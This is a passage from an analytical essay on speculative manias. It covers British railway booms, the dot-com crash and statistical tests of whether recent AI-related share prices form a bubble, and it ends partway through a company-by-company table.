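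Some of the dividend growth may not have been real either. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, describes how a company could count the revenue from a partly finished branch before it paid any dividend on the shares that had financed the branch. This made the dividend on the older shares look better than the business justified. Odlyzko doesn't think fraud caused the disaster, even though George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from shareholders. Doctored accounts hid the low returns on new lines for a while, but those returns would have been low without the fraud.

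### Shares that worked like borrowed money

The railways of the 1840s also let investors pay for shares in instalments, and Campbell points out that this works like borrowing. Suppose investors think a fully paid £50 share will be worth £55. A share with £5 paid and £45 still owed is then worth £10. If the expected value rises to £60, a gain of 9 percent, the part-paid share rises to £15, a gain of 50 percent. If the expected value drops to £45, a fall of 18 percent, the part-paid share is worth nothing. Shares in the established lines fell by about 18 percent in the autumn of 1845.

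A person of modest means could take a very large gamble with a small deposit. The calls also came at a terrible time, because companies spent the most in 1847, the year of a financial crisis. Shareholders who needed cash for one railway may well have sold their shares in another.

Part-paid shares can make prices swing more, but they can't explain why the finished railways earned so little. Campbell found that new lines were priced lower relative to their capital than established lines that paid dividends, so investors did see that the new lines were riskier. Even so, the prices were evidently too high. In 1849, a committee investigating the York and North Midland found that the parts authorised before the mania were earning 7 percent on their cost, while those authorised in 1845 earned 0.6 percent and those authorised in 1846 earned less than 0.1 percent.

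### Too many railways, or too few passengers?

Campbell blames the lower dividends mainly on the expansion of the network, along with the bad economy. Odlyzko puts more weight on forecasts that were wrong from the start. The two explanations overlap a good deal, since a forecast that ignores competitors is a wrong forecast, but evidence from some railway lines helps distinguish them.

The East Anglian, formed in 1847 from three small companies, was a bad investment even without competition. Its promoters told Parliament that it would cost £8,786 a mile and earn £1,070 a mile each year. It cost £18,342 a mile, and in 1855, with the economy steady and no trouble from other railways, it earned £687 a mile. In Harrogate, by contrast, there were passengers, but three lines had to share them.

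The timing of the fall in share prices also favours Odlyzko. If investors had responded promptly to news about how much track was coming, prices should have fallen during 1846, when Parliament authorised a record mileage, but shares in the established railways held steady all year. Campbell's best reply is that nobody could have learned about the potato blight or the crisis of 1847 from coach statistics, and that Britain's GDP fell by 12 percent between 1847 and 1850. Investors in the established railways had fair reasons for optimism in early 1845, but those reasons look much weaker by the end of 1846, after Parliament had authorised the new track.

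Historians also disagree about who was to blame for the extra track. Established railways built most of it, not the new companies of the mania. Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain*, argue that the established railways were defending their positions and that their managers had not failed, since a company might lose money on a branch but lose more if a rival built it. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, replies that the established railways started the expansion. If that is right, they helped create the competition they were defending against.

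One theory is that prices fall because a whole economy is about to depend on a technology. It doesn't explain much about the railway manias, although Pástor and Veronesi found some support for it in American railways. "The Greatest Bubble in History" (Campbell and Turner, 2010) found little evidence for it in Britain.

### Did American railways arrive before their customers?

Britain already had towns and coach passengers when its railways were built. It was less clear that railways in the American Midwest would have customers when they opened. The economist Joseph Schumpeter believed that companies in the region had built ahead of demand, laying track through country with too little traffic to support it and hoping that settlers would follow.

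The economic historian Albert Fishlow tested this idea on railroads built before the Civil War in *American Railroads and the Transformation of the Antebellum Economy* (1965). If Schumpeter was right, the first lines should have gone through thinly settled land and earned poor profits that improved as farmers moved in. Fishlow found that companies mostly built first in places that already had many farms and a lot of grain to ship, and that new lines tended to earn reasonable profits early on.

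Part of the reason is that settlers were speculating too. Farmers bought land where they expected a railway, so they had crops to send to market by the time it opened. Fishlow called this anticipatory settlement. It makes the phrase "ahead of demand" ambiguous, because the customers would not have come without the promise of a railway, but they were already there when it opened, which was what mattered to investors.

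American railway shares still fell in the crash of 1853 to 1857 that Pástor and Veronesi studied. Some of those shares belonged to companies outside the Midwest, so the two findings don't cover exactly the same railways. But they suggest that an industry can have a severe bust even if most of its companies build where customers already are.

### The Northern Pacific

The Northern Pacific built its railway before most of its customers had arrived. Congress chartered it in 1864 to connect Lake Superior with the Pacific coast, across land where very few settlers lived. The company received a huge grant of land along the route but, unlike the first transcontinental railway, no government loan. It planned to sell the land to settlers and then earn money by carrying their crops and supplies. The business model was clear, but it depended on settlers who would take years to arrive.

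In 1870 the banker Jay Cooke, famous for selling government bonds to ordinary Americans during the Civil War, agreed to sell $100 million of the railway's bonds at 7.3 percent interest. War between France and Prussia spoiled his attempt to sell them in Europe, and sales at home were disappointing. Cooke's bank lent the railway millions of dollars to keep construction going. By the summer of 1873 the track had reached the Missouri River at Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota, with most of the route still to build.

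Cooke's bank closed on 18 September 1873. Two days later the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days, and a long depression followed. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875, its bondholders exchanged their bonds for shares, and the line didn't reach the Pacific until 1883.

Debt made the wait much more dangerous. Suppose a line costs $10 million and earns nothing for six years. If shareholders paid for it, they get no dividends and the share price may collapse, but the company owes them nothing. If the company borrowed the money at 7.3 percent, it owes $730,000 a year in interest, or almost $4.4 million over the six years. It has to borrow more to pay that, which it can do only while lenders still believe in it.

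The British lines of the 1830s raised about three-quarters of their money from shares, whereas the Northern Pacific relied mostly on debt. During the worst years, the British companies could legally require their shareholders to pay in more money. This was miserable for the shareholders, but it got the railways built. Debt wasn't the only difference, because the Northern Pacific also had a longer and emptier route.

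The panic fits the lag claim quite well, since early revenue would have made the railway much less dependent on Cooke. It fits the trigger claim badly because low revenue was no surprise. Nobody could have expected a half-built line across the plains to cover its costs by 1873. The supply of willing lenders ran out. A financial crisis in Vienna that May had already made European investors more cautious about American railways.

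### What went wrong in each case

The business model wasn't the main problem in any of these cases. In the 1830s companies misjudged the cost of construction, but the business was good enough to survive the mistake. In the 1840s they built too many lines, some competing with each other and some where there was too little traffic for any line to pay. The Northern Pacific expected settlers to come sooner than they did and borrowed money to cover the wait. The American crash of the 1850s is harder to classify, but a shortage of customers for the new midwestern lines doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

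Investors in 1845 didn't know what profit margin a new branch line would earn, but the same is true of almost any investment, including a new bakery in a town that already has four. One could defend the popular explanation by counting the margin as part of the business model. But if not knowing how many competitors there will be counts as not knowing the business model, the claim about uncertainty loses most of its meaning.

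The British cases also suggest that proof of profits can feed a mania. In the 1830s, investors had one successful passenger line to copy, and they committed about 8 percent of a year's GDP. Ten years later, when dozens of lines paid dividends and investors knew how a railway makes money, they spent more than twice as much without knowing how many railways could be profitable at once.

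## Company records from the dot-com years: whether later revenue meant larger losses

eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999 and shut down in March 2001, so it looks like perfect evidence that companies with little revenue lose the most. The details fit less well. The $30 million was for the financial year that ended in March 1999. In the following year eToys sold about $150 million worth of toys and lost more than that. Goldfarb and Kirsch date its $7.7 billion valuation to February 2000, but Demers and Lev (2000), in *A Rude Awakening*, list the company at $3.1 billion at the end of 1999 and $1.8 billion on 28 February 2000. The $7.7 billion probably belongs to an earlier peak. If so, eToys had lost about three-quarters of its value before the Nasdaq index reached its record on 10 March.

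By November 2000, eToys shares had fallen 93 percent, from $86 to $6.25. The company did not announce until December that its Christmas sales would be about half of what it had expected, and that news led to its failure.

Amazon was losing money too. It had its first full year of profit in 2003, nine years after its founding, which was longer than eToys existed. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, published in strategy+business, reports that Amazon's total losses still exceeded its total profits by $2 billion after 2005. But Amazon had more revenue than eToys, with sales of $1.6 billion in 1999, and its market value fell less. Between 28 February and 31 May 2000 it fell by 25 percent, while that of eToys fell by 67 percent.

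Google had almost no revenue when two venture capital firms led a $25 million investment in it in June 1999. It started selling advertisements next to search results in 2000, made a profit in 2001, and in 2002 began auctioning advertisements that companies paid for by the click. These auctions became its main source of revenue. Another company, GoTo.com, had been auctioning places in search results since 1998. Demers and Lev list GoTo's value as $2.9 billion in late February 2000 and $0.7 billion three months later. Yahoo bought it in 2003 for about $1.6 billion. Investors who paid the February 2000 price lost money even though auctioning search advertisements proved to be a very good business.

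Four companies are too few to support a firm conclusion about the lag claim. The dot-com years provide the most direct test because hundreds of internet companies with very different revenues faced the same market on the same days.

### How investors valued companies without profits

Most internet companies had no earnings, so investors compared share prices with sales or the number of website visitors. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that in February 2000 investors valued a Yahoo customer three times as highly as an Amazon customer. Investors explained the gap by saying advertising would have higher margins than retail.

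These prices were not random. The accounting researchers Brett Trueman, Franco Wong and Xiao-Jun Zhang found that internet companies were worth more if they had higher gross profit (sales minus the direct cost of what they sold) and more visitors. Demers and Lev studied 84 companies that served consumers, and reduced a long list of traffic statistics to three measures:

- reach, meaning how many people visited the site
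- stickiness, meaning how long they stayed
- loyalty, meaning how often they came back

Companies that did well on these measures had higher share prices relative to their sales in 1999, and they still did in 2000 after the crash, so investors evidently still cared about visitors.

Investors changed their minds about spending after the crash. Advertising is recorded as a cost, which makes a company's loss larger, but if it brings in customers who will keep buying for years, it is more like the purchase of a warehouse. Demers and Lev found that in 1999, companies that spent more on marketing and product development relative to their sales had higher share prices, as one would expect if investors believed in getting big first. After the crash, they could no longer find this link. A partnership with AOL, the internet provider, was also associated with a higher share price in 1999 but not in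 2000.

Product development spending was still associated with higher share prices at the end of February 2000, but apparently not at the end of May. This is unusually direct evidence that investors changed their minds about how companies would make money, but it doesn't show that the change caused the crash, because prices collapsed between those dates. Investors may have sold because they had lost faith in the spending, or they may have lost faith because prices were falling and nobody would fund it any more.

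### How fast the companies had to grow

Ofek and Richardson, in *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, asked what investors in 400 internet companies had to believe. They generously assumed that every company already had the profit margin of its traditional competitors. The 50 online commerce companies had combined sales of $4.5 billion, combined losses of $3.6 billion and a market value of $72.7 billion. At the ordinary retail margin of 1.9 percent, their sales would have produced a profit of $85 million. Investors were therefore paying 856 times this hypothetical profit.

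For all 400 companies the ratio was 605. Suppose it would fall to a more normal 20 over ten years. Even if investors were content to earn nothing in the meantime, profits would have to grow each year by

(605/20)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 40.6 percent

This is a thirtyfold increase in a decade. If investors wanted a return of 16 percent a year, profits would have to grow by 63 percent a year. Only about 2 percent of American companies grew profits by more than 31 percent a year over ten-year periods between 1951 and 1998, and an entire industry would have had to exceed that rate.

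Even Amazon, the great success among the online commerce companies, fell short of the average earnings growth that investors needed from the group. At a 1.9 percent margin, it would have earned about $31 million on its 1999 sales. In 2009 it earned $902 million, 29 times as much. The group needed a 43-fold increase to bring its implied price-earnings ratio from 856 to 20. Uncertainty about growth can justify a higher price than a single forecast does, as Pástor and Veronesi argued about Nasdaq, but a few companies would have had to do far better than Amazon to make up for all the failures.

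This arithmetic could not show when the crash would come. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson report an index of internet shares that stood at 830 at the end of November 1999. An investor who did the calculations then and bet against the shares would have seen the index rise to 1,030 by 1 March 2000 before it fell to 430 by the end of April.

### Sales and profits at listing

Prospectuses contain the evidence needed for a fair test of the lag claim, because companies must disclose their past sales and profits to sell shares to the public. The economist Jay Ritter has collected these figures for American listings since 1980.

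Records of companies going public show how much investors' standards changed. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) reports that 205 technology companies went public in 1995, and 71 percent of them were profitable. Their median yearly sales were $21 million, and their median price at the end of the first day of trading was 5.8 times sales. In 1999, 370 technology companies went public, and only 14 percent were profitable. Median sales were $12 million, and the median price was 43 times sales.

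A companion set of tables, Ritter (2025), in *Initial Public Offerings*, follows 9,181 companies of all kinds for three years after their first day of trading. Ritter reports returns both with and without the companies that listed in 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one set from the other gives approximate results for the 856 companies of those two years:

| Company at listing | Number, 1999–2000 | First-day rise | Return over next three years | Same return for listings in other years |
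|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales under $100 million, making a loss | 575 | 76% | −70% | 5% |
| Sales under $100 million, making a profit | 79 | 48% | −29% | 28% |
| Sales over $100 million, making a loss | 93 | 39% | −36% | 33% |
| Sales over $100 million, making a profit | 109 | 34% | 4% | 42% |

(The sales are in 2024 dollars. The dividing line was about $54 million at the time.)

In the dot-com boom, investors lost more on companies whose revenue was further away. Companies with small sales and no profit had by far the worst returns. Companies with larger sales and a profit were the only group that made money for investors, in a period when the whole stock market lost about a fifth of its value. Low sales and a lack of profit were each associated with returns 30 to 40 percentage points lower.

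Some of the difference between loss-making and profitable companies comes from their industries. About four in five of the loss-making companies were technology companies, compared with fewer than half of the profitable ones. Technology listings from these years lost about 66 percent on average, and other listings about 17 percent. If profits had made no difference among technology listings or among the others, the mix of industries would have put the loss-making companies about 17 points behind the profitable ones. They were about 55 points behind, so industry explains less than a third of the gap.

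Small companies with losses are also poor investments in ordinary times, as the last column of the table shows. But for companies with larger sales, a loss at listing normally made a difference of only about 9 points, compared with about 40 in 1999 and 2000.

The larger losses could come from the high starting price as well as the wait for revenue. Shares in the small loss-making companies rose by 76 percent on their first day, before the three years began, so they had further to fall. This is compatible with the popular explanation that investors overpay because earnings are missing.

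Comparing the booms of 1999 and 2021 gives less support to the lag claim, because much higher revenue among technology companies in 2021 did not make new listings as a whole any safer. The technology companies that listed in 2021 had median sales of $208 million, about ten times as much as those of 1999 after inflation. Yet shares in the 311 companies of all kinds that listed in 2021 lost 49 percent on average over three years, almost the same as the 48 percent for the 476 listings of 1999, even though the wider market rose after 2021 and fell after 1999. However, the 2021 group included 89 drug and biotechnology companies, most of which had no sales, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022.

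### Five weeks in which almost everything fell

Revenue does much less to explain the first and steepest part of the crash. Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, followed 456 internet companies, whose shares fell by 58 percent on average between 10 March and 17 April 2000. Together they lost almost $700 billion in value.

Demers and Lev compared their consumer companies at the end of February and May. Neither revenue nor other measures of size predicted which companies' price-to-sales ratios would fall most. The ratios fell further for companies whose prices had been high relative to their web traffic and finances, or that had listed more recently. The sample had at most 84 companies, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of revenue. A plausible reading of these results and Ritter's is that investors first sold nearly everything, and that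 companies with sales and profits held up better over the next few years.

Bad results don't explain the timing well either. Most internet companies had reported their Christmas sales by early February, but the internet index kept rising for several more weeks. They didn't report results for the first quarter of 2000 until about the middle of April or later, when most of the fall was over. The three worst days Schultz identifies were 3, 12 and 14 April. Talks to settle the US government's competition case against Microsoft collapsed just before 3 April, and official figures on 14 April showed higher inflation than expected. The claim that bad results triggered the fall fits online shops better, because their shares started falling earlier, after the disappointing Christmas of 1999.

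Ofek and Richardson link the crash to the end of lock-ups, which usually kept founders and early backers from selling for six months after a listing. So many companies had listed in 1999 that by the summer of 2000 almost $300 billion of shares had become free to trade. Sales by insiders rose steeply from January 2000. A founder who thinks the shares are overpriced, or who wants to buy a house, will sell when the lock-up ends whether the company earns revenue early or late.

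Evidence from individual companies partly supports this. In the 305 listings that Ofek and Richardson examined, shares fell by about 2 percent more than other internet shares in the two days up to the end of a lock-up, and trading roughly doubled. The shares kept drifting down afterwards, which is consistent with insiders selling gradually. Before the crash, the difference in returns between the six months before a lock-up ended and the six months after, including the days around it, was about 35 percent.

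If lock-ups caused the crash, companies whose insiders still couldn't sell should have held up best. Schultz found the opposite:

| Lock-up during the crash | Fall in share price |
|---|---|
| Still in force | 61% |
| Ending or recently ended | 61% |
| Ended at least three months earlier | 54% |

Perhaps selling in some companies frightened investors in all of them. Schultz tested this by checking whether internet shares overall did worse when more lock-ups ended, and found at most a weak link. By his highest estimate, lock-ups account for 13 percentage points of the 58 percent fall. The general decline in the stock market accounts for 42 points, since internet shares tended to move about two and a half times as much as the market. Selling that built up over several months might not show in this test, so lock-ups may well have contributed. But they probably weren't the main cause.

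Schultz also calculated that in the 20 months before the peak, investors traded about 3 percent of an internet company's shares each day. Only about a fifth of the shares were in public hands, so the average public owner kept a share for about seven trading days. Hardly anyone who holds a share for a week is waiting for revenue. Like the laboratory traders who had to leave before the dividend, these owners depended on finding another buyer, and a company's revenue can't keep its share price up if there are no more buyers.

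### Running out of money

If a company has $60 million in the bank and spends $10 million more than it takes in each quarter, its cash will last six quarters at that rate. On 20 March 2000, the financial weekly Barron's ranked 207 internet companies by how long their cash would last and warned that 51 of them could run out within a year.

The article came out ten days after the Nasdaq peak, so it can't have started the fall, though it may have made it worse. The ranking was based on the assumption that companies would raise no more money. That would have been a poor assumption for most of them before March 2000, because a company with two quarters of cash could sell more shares, but it was often correct after the crash. A cash ranking can show which companies will fail if funding stops, but not when funding will stop.

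Demers and Lev found that a company's cash relative to its cash flow was linked to its price both before and after the crash. This result is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it implies that among companies burning cash, those with enough to last longer had lower prices relative to their sales. Elizabeth Demers and Philip Joos later modelled which companies fail after listing, using American listings from 1980 to 2000. Accounting figures in the prospectus helped to predict failure, and different figures mattered for technology companies and for others. Such a model can rank companies by risk on any given day, but its estimate for a risky company usually changes little between January and March.

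The online grocer Webvan could have survived a wait for profits, but it expanded too fast. In the first half of 1999 it had sales of $395,000 and lost $35.1 million. strategy+business reports that it nevertheless signed a $1 billion contract for 26 automated distribution centres, each able to sell as much as 18 supermarkets. It built three, ran them at 30 to 40 percent of capacity, and filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

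It was clear who would pay Webvan and for what, but the company didn't know how many customers it would get, and it built capacity as if it did. FreshDirect, a later and similar delivery service, expanded from a single centre in New York and became profitable around 2006. It also took years to attract customers, but it had far less idle capacity to pay for in the meantime.

### Companies that had plenty of revenue

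Ofek and Richardson included only pure internet companies, which excluded telecoms carriers and the network equipment maker Cisco. Demers and Lev studied only companies that served consumers. These choices make sense for research on dot-coms, but they leave out some of the largest companies that collapsed despite having revenue.

Cisco sold equipment that directs traffic around the internet. In the financial year ending in July 2000, it had sales of $18.9 billion and a profit of $2.7 billion. Its shares peaked at $80 in March 2000, when the company was worth about 200 times that profit, and fell to less than $9 in October 2002. They did not close above the old peak until December 2025.

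The order of events at Cisco does not fit the trigger claim well. By the end of 2000 its shares had lost half their value, but its quarterly sales were still growing, and it did not miss analysts' profit forecasts until February 2001. Sales then dropped from $6.7 billion in one quarter to $4.7 billion in the next. Investors may have expected this drop, since many of Cisco's customers were losing access to funding, but for most of a year there was no revenue shortfall at Cisco for them to react to.

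Telecoms carriers also had revenue. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the oceans, had sales of $3.8 billion in 2000 and went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. WorldCom reported sales of $35 billion for 2001 and went bankrupt in July 2002. WorldCom had falsified its accounts, so it is poor evidence of whether real revenue protects a company. But both companies had borrowed heavily, and the industry had laid far more cable than its customers needed. Customers had been paying for phone calls for more than a century, so the industry's mistake was about how much capacity they would use and at what price.

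Some of the revenue in these industries came from the boom. Suppose a startup raises $100 million and spends $40 million of it on network equipment, data centre space and advertisements on popular websites. Its suppliers record $40 million of genuine sales, but the money comes from the startup's investors, and the sales end when they stop funding it. Exodus Communications, which rented data centre space to internet companies, had a market value of $22.8 billion in February 2000, according to Demers and Lev. It more than tripled its revenue that year and went bankrupt in September 2001. Yahoo was profitable in 2000, but many of its advertisers were internet companies, and its shares had lost more than 90 percent of their value by the autumn of 2001.

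Counting such companies as having "revenue already present at the peak" would be correct but misleading, because their revenue did not show that people outside the boom would pay enough to support the industry. A better test of the lag claim would count only sales to customers who could have kept paying after the boom ended. None of these studies separates those sales from the rest.

### How many companies survived

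Most people greatly overestimate how many dot-coms failed. People asked informally for a strategy+business article usually guessed about 90 percent. Goldfarb and Kirsch followed a random sample of companies that sought venture capital in 1999, and 48 percent were still in business five years later. In a separate study of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses, 55 percent remained active for at least two years after the Nasdaq reached its low in September 2002. Restaurants have a well-understood way of making money, yet only 39 percent of independent restaurants in one study survived for three years.

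A company can survive and still lose most of its investors' money, as when its shares list at $50 and trade at $2 five years later. The sample also consisted of companies seeking venture capital, and a small company that never raised much money can't lose much. These survival rates are therefore compatible with Ritter's 70 percent losses. But they do show that many companies with unproven business models survived, which weakens any argument that relies on famous failures such as eToys and Webvan.

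Goldfarb, Kirsch and David Miller conclude that there may have been too few dot-coms. Investors believed that the first company to get big would win its market, so they put huge sums into a few early companies in each market. Spreading the money across more companies would have tested more business models and made each failure cheaper. On this view, funding companies before anyone knew how they would make money was reasonable and even necessary, because somebody had to pay for the experiments. The mistake was to spend on a large scale before finding out what worked.

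Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found something similar in a 2013 study of American startups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Startups funded in hot markets, when many others were also getting money, were more likely to fail than those funded in quieter times, but the ones that went public were worth more on the day they listed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors in hot markets back riskier and more inventive companies, not simply worse ones. The higher values on listing day could partly reflect stock investors' excitement at the time, but the successful companies from hot markets also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

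## Statistical tests on share prices: whether booms that end in crashes can be picked out

The Nobel prize-winning economist Eugene Fama doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall, and argues that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the fall. If busts follow from something investors could have seen during the boom, such as missing revenue, it should be possible to prove him wrong by using it to predict the fall.

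Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tried to pick out the booms that end in crashes, using the share prices of American industries from 1928 to 2012. They looked for run-ups, in which an industry's shares returned at least 100 percent over two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. If the market returned 30 percent, an industry had to return 130 percent. They also required a return of 50 percent over five years, to leave out industries that were only recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 percent from any point in the following two years.

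They counted every run-up, including those that ended well. Of the 40 in the United States, 21 crashed. In a second sample from 31 other countries, covering 1987 to 2012, 53 of 107 crashed. A run-up therefore had roughly an even chance of ending in a crash, compared with a 14 percent chance for an American industry in an ordinary two-year period.

Larger run-ups crashed more often:

| Minimum return over two years | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups abroad | Share that crashed |
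|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Investors still couldn't count on making money by selling after a run-up. In the two years after the 40 American run-ups, the industries and the market both returned about zero on average. The industries that crashed lost 42 percent, while the others gained 46 percent. Those that crashed usually kept rising before they peaked, by 30 percent on average over about six months. Greenwood and colleagues' method picks out computer software in March 1999, and software shares then rose another 59 percent before peaking. It also picks out software in August 1978, and those shares more than doubled over the next two years. Average returns were worse after the very largest run-ups, but there were too few of these to rule out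 chance.

So Fama is mostly right about average returns, but a crash is much easier to predict than he suggests. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because many of the run-ups belong to the same booms. Nine of the 21 American crashes followed run-ups that first qualified in 1928–29 or 1999–2000. The results also depend on the two-year limit for counting a crash. Construction qualified in October 2003 and gained 68 percent over the next two years, so it counts as a run-up without a crash, although the American housing bust came soon afterwards.

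### What set the crashes apart

Greenwood and colleagues compared the run-ups that crashed with those that didn't, using only information available when each run-up first qualified. In the American run-ups that crashed:

- share prices had become more volatile over the past year
- 34 percent of companies had recently gone public or issued a lot of new shares, compared with 22 percent in the other run-ups
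- the shares of younger companies had risen more than those of older ones
- more of the price rise had come in the second year, which they call acceleration
- shares were more expensive relative to book value, and the whole stock market was more expensive relative to its earnings

Company age was a less reliable guide. Abroad, the industries that crashed had younger companies than the others, but in the United States they had older ones. Heavy trading didn't help predict crashes either, because it was common in all run-ups.

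If someone checks eleven features against 40 episodes, a few will probably seem to matter by chance. Greenwood and colleagues used a correction meant to keep false findings to about one in ten. Six features passed in the United States and eight passed abroad.

Sales growth did not distinguish the run-ups that ended in crashes, since sales were growing fast in nearly all of them. Greenwood and colleagues did not test industry profits. The only earnings in their study are those of the whole stock market.

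This is weak evidence against the lag claim, because sales growth is a poor measure of how far away revenue is. A company whose sales go from $1 million to $3 million grows as fast as one whose sales go from $1 billion to $3 billion. Greenwood and colleagues also had to leave out companies without two years of sales figures when they calculated growth, and the popular explanation is mostly about these companies.

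Their list of industries is more informative. It includes crashes in tobacco after a run-up in 1961, in steel after run-ups in 1937 and 2007, and in coal after one in 2008, when investors already knew how coal mines made money. Five industries had both a run-up that crashed and one that didn't. Restaurant and hotel shares gained 34 percent in the two years after their 1967 run-up and lost 53 percent after their 1972 run-up, though restaurants made money in much the same way both times. Most of these run-ups were not technology manias, so they can't show what causes one, but they do show that shares can rise steeply and crash without an unproven business model.

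*Does Accounting Information Identify Bubbles for Fama?* (Arif and Sul, 2023) came closer to testing whether companies had spent too far ahead of their earnings. Arif and Sul studied 240 run-ups in 49 countries between 1992 and 2020, of which 114 crashed. For each industry, they measured how fast companies' net operating assets were growing. These are assets such as buildings, equipment and unsold goods, minus what the companies owed in the ordinary course of business.

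Heavy investment of this kind made a crash more likely. Over the next two years, the tenth of run-ups with the least investment returned 16 percent on average, while the tenth with the most investment lost about 4 percent. Of the 13 features considered, only this one passed all the checks for chance findings. After heavy investment, companies' earnings also fell further short of analysts' forecasts.

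These results fit the overbuilding models well. They also suggest a rising discount rate can't explain everything, since it wouldn't make earnings disappoint. However, investment figures look the same whether an industry is building quickly for customers who are already waiting or for customers who are ten years away. Arif and Sul also don't show that earnings disappointed before share prices fell, as the trigger claim requires. Their measure suits railways and data centres better than dot-coms, because it would hardly have picked up the money eToys spent on its brand.

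### How tests for explosive prices work

Acceleration is also what the most widely used statistical bubble tests look for. These tests start from a series of prices, such as the monthly level of the Nasdaq index after inflation. The researcher takes logarithms, so that a rise of 10 percent counts the same at any price, and then estimates

change in log price this month = a + b × (log price last month) + news

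If b is zero, the price follows a random walk, so its current level does not help predict its next change. If b is negative, high prices tend to fall back. If b is positive, the price grows faster the higher it gets, which statisticians call explosive growth. A share that rises by 5 percent every month for a year goes from $100 to about $180, but its growth is not explosive because the rate is constant. A share that rises from $100 by 1 percent in the first month, 2 percent in the second and so on up to 12 percent reaches about $212, and these tests are designed to detect this kind of growth.

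The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed the standard method for dating an explosive episode:

1. Choose a month, and take every stretch of data that ends in that month and is longer than a set minimum, often three or four years.
2. Estimate b for each stretch, and keep the result with the strongest evidence that b is positive.
3. Simulate thousands of random walks to find a threshold that they rarely exceed by chance, for example only 5 percent of the time.
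4. Repeat this for every month. The episode starts when the result rises above the threshold and ends when it drops back below.

This procedure doesn't use revenue. Wang and Chen point out that such a test can show that prices were explosive but can't prove that investors were irrational.

### Taking technology out of the price

Chen and colleagues measured how often the standard test for bubbles gives a false alarm when a new technology arrives. They simulated share prices in a world where a technology raises dividend growth for a while and there is never a bubble. The test should have given a false alarm in 5 percent of the simulations, but it gave one in 93 percent. When they applied the test to the ratio of prices to dividends instead, it gave a false alarm every time.

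They then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. They estimated how the Nasdaq index moved with productivity, investment in information technology and the number of patents granted. For these estimates they used periods they assumed had no bubble, 1975 to 1990 for the dot-com boom and 2006 to 2019 for the AI rally. They then predicted the index during each boom and tested whether the gap between the actual and predicted index was explosive.

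For the dot-com years, the standard test finds explosive prices in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. After the adjustment, it finds them only from December 1999 to March 2000. That would make most of the boom a reasonable response to technology, with a short period of speculation at the end.

The evidence for that final burst is fragile. The test result was 1.95, which is above the threshold at the 10 percent level (1.92) but below the one at the 5 percent level (2.18). The result fell below the 10 percent threshold as well when Chen and colleagues ended the bubble-free period in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990, or used technology figures from three months earlier. It rose above both thresholds when they added measures of the wider economy.

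For the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, the adjusted test found no explosive behavior. The test statistic was −0.28, far below the threshold of 1.81 for significance at the 10 percent level, and it stayed below the threshold for all 121 bubble-free periods the researchers tried. One version with nine measures instead of three exceeded the 10 percent threshold, which the researchers attribute to noise. The Nasdaq was on average about 17 percent lower than their model predicted.

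The adjustment made less difference to the AI result than Chen and colleagues suggest by contrasting it with the dot-com boom. Even without the adjustment, the standard test didn't find an explosive episode in the Nasdaq after 2000.

### When investment counts as value

Chen and colleagues' method works only if productivity, technology investment and patents reliably predict future profits. People disagree about whether investment in AI will turn into profits, so anyone who applies the method to AI has to assume an answer to the main question.

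Their estimates show how large this assumption is. In the AI version, if companies invest 10 percent more in information technology and nothing else changes, the predicted level of the Nasdaq rises by about 23 percent, whether or not any customer ever pays for what they build. In the dot-com version, the same increase in investment raises the predicted index by only about 4 percent. If Chen and colleagues had used the older relationship for the 2020s, they would probably have predicted much lower prices and found a larger gap. When they tested whether the relationship was stable within each period, they found that it wasn't.

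A model of this kind would have valued British railway shares far more highly in the 1840s because of the surge in construction, even though the new lines were about to bring dividends down. Arif and Sul instead treat heavy investment as a warning of a crash. Either interpretation can be right, depending on whether the customers come.

A boom can also fund investment that makes its high share prices look justified. Suppose speculation pushes a share $50 above what it is worth, and the company sells new shares at that price and spends the money on computers. If the extra computers raise the model's predicted price by $30, the test will show a gap of only $20. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that a bubble found after the adjustment is probably real, and may be larger than it looks, while a failure to find one doesn't prove there was none. By this reasoning, their dot-com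 finding is stronger than their AI finding, although the dot-com result only just passed the test.

They checked whether share returns predicted later changes in the technology measures during the two booms, and found no sign that they did. This is somewhat reassuring, but a boom's effect on patents or productivity could easily take several years to appear.

### AI shares company by company

An index can hide what happens to individual companies. Sarkar and Wells (*Is There an AI Bubble?*, 2026) tested the daily share prices of twelve large technology and chip companies for bubbles, using a method that allows for changes in volatility. A test that assumes steady volatility can mistake larger daily swings for a bubble. An older test of that kind found a bubble in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from June to November 2023, but Sarkar and Wells's test did not.

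They also used different thresholds for the start and end of an episode, because a price that has just been explosive doesn't behave like a random walk. To avoid counting brief jumps, they required the result to stay above the starting threshold for two months.

Chen and colleagues tested seven of the same companies, first using prices alone and then after adjusting for each company's revenue and research spending per share. Here revenue finally enters the model:

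| Company | Chen and colleagues, prices alone | Chen and colleagues, adjusted | Sarkar and Wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Explosive | Not explosive | October 2025 onwards |
| Tesla | Explosive, July 2020 to December 2021 | Explosive | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | Explosive, January 2024 onwards | Not explosive | January to August 2024 |
| Microsoft | Explosive for most of 2019 to early 2026 | Not explosive | Nothing sustained |
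| Meta | Not explosive | Not explosive | A brief episode |
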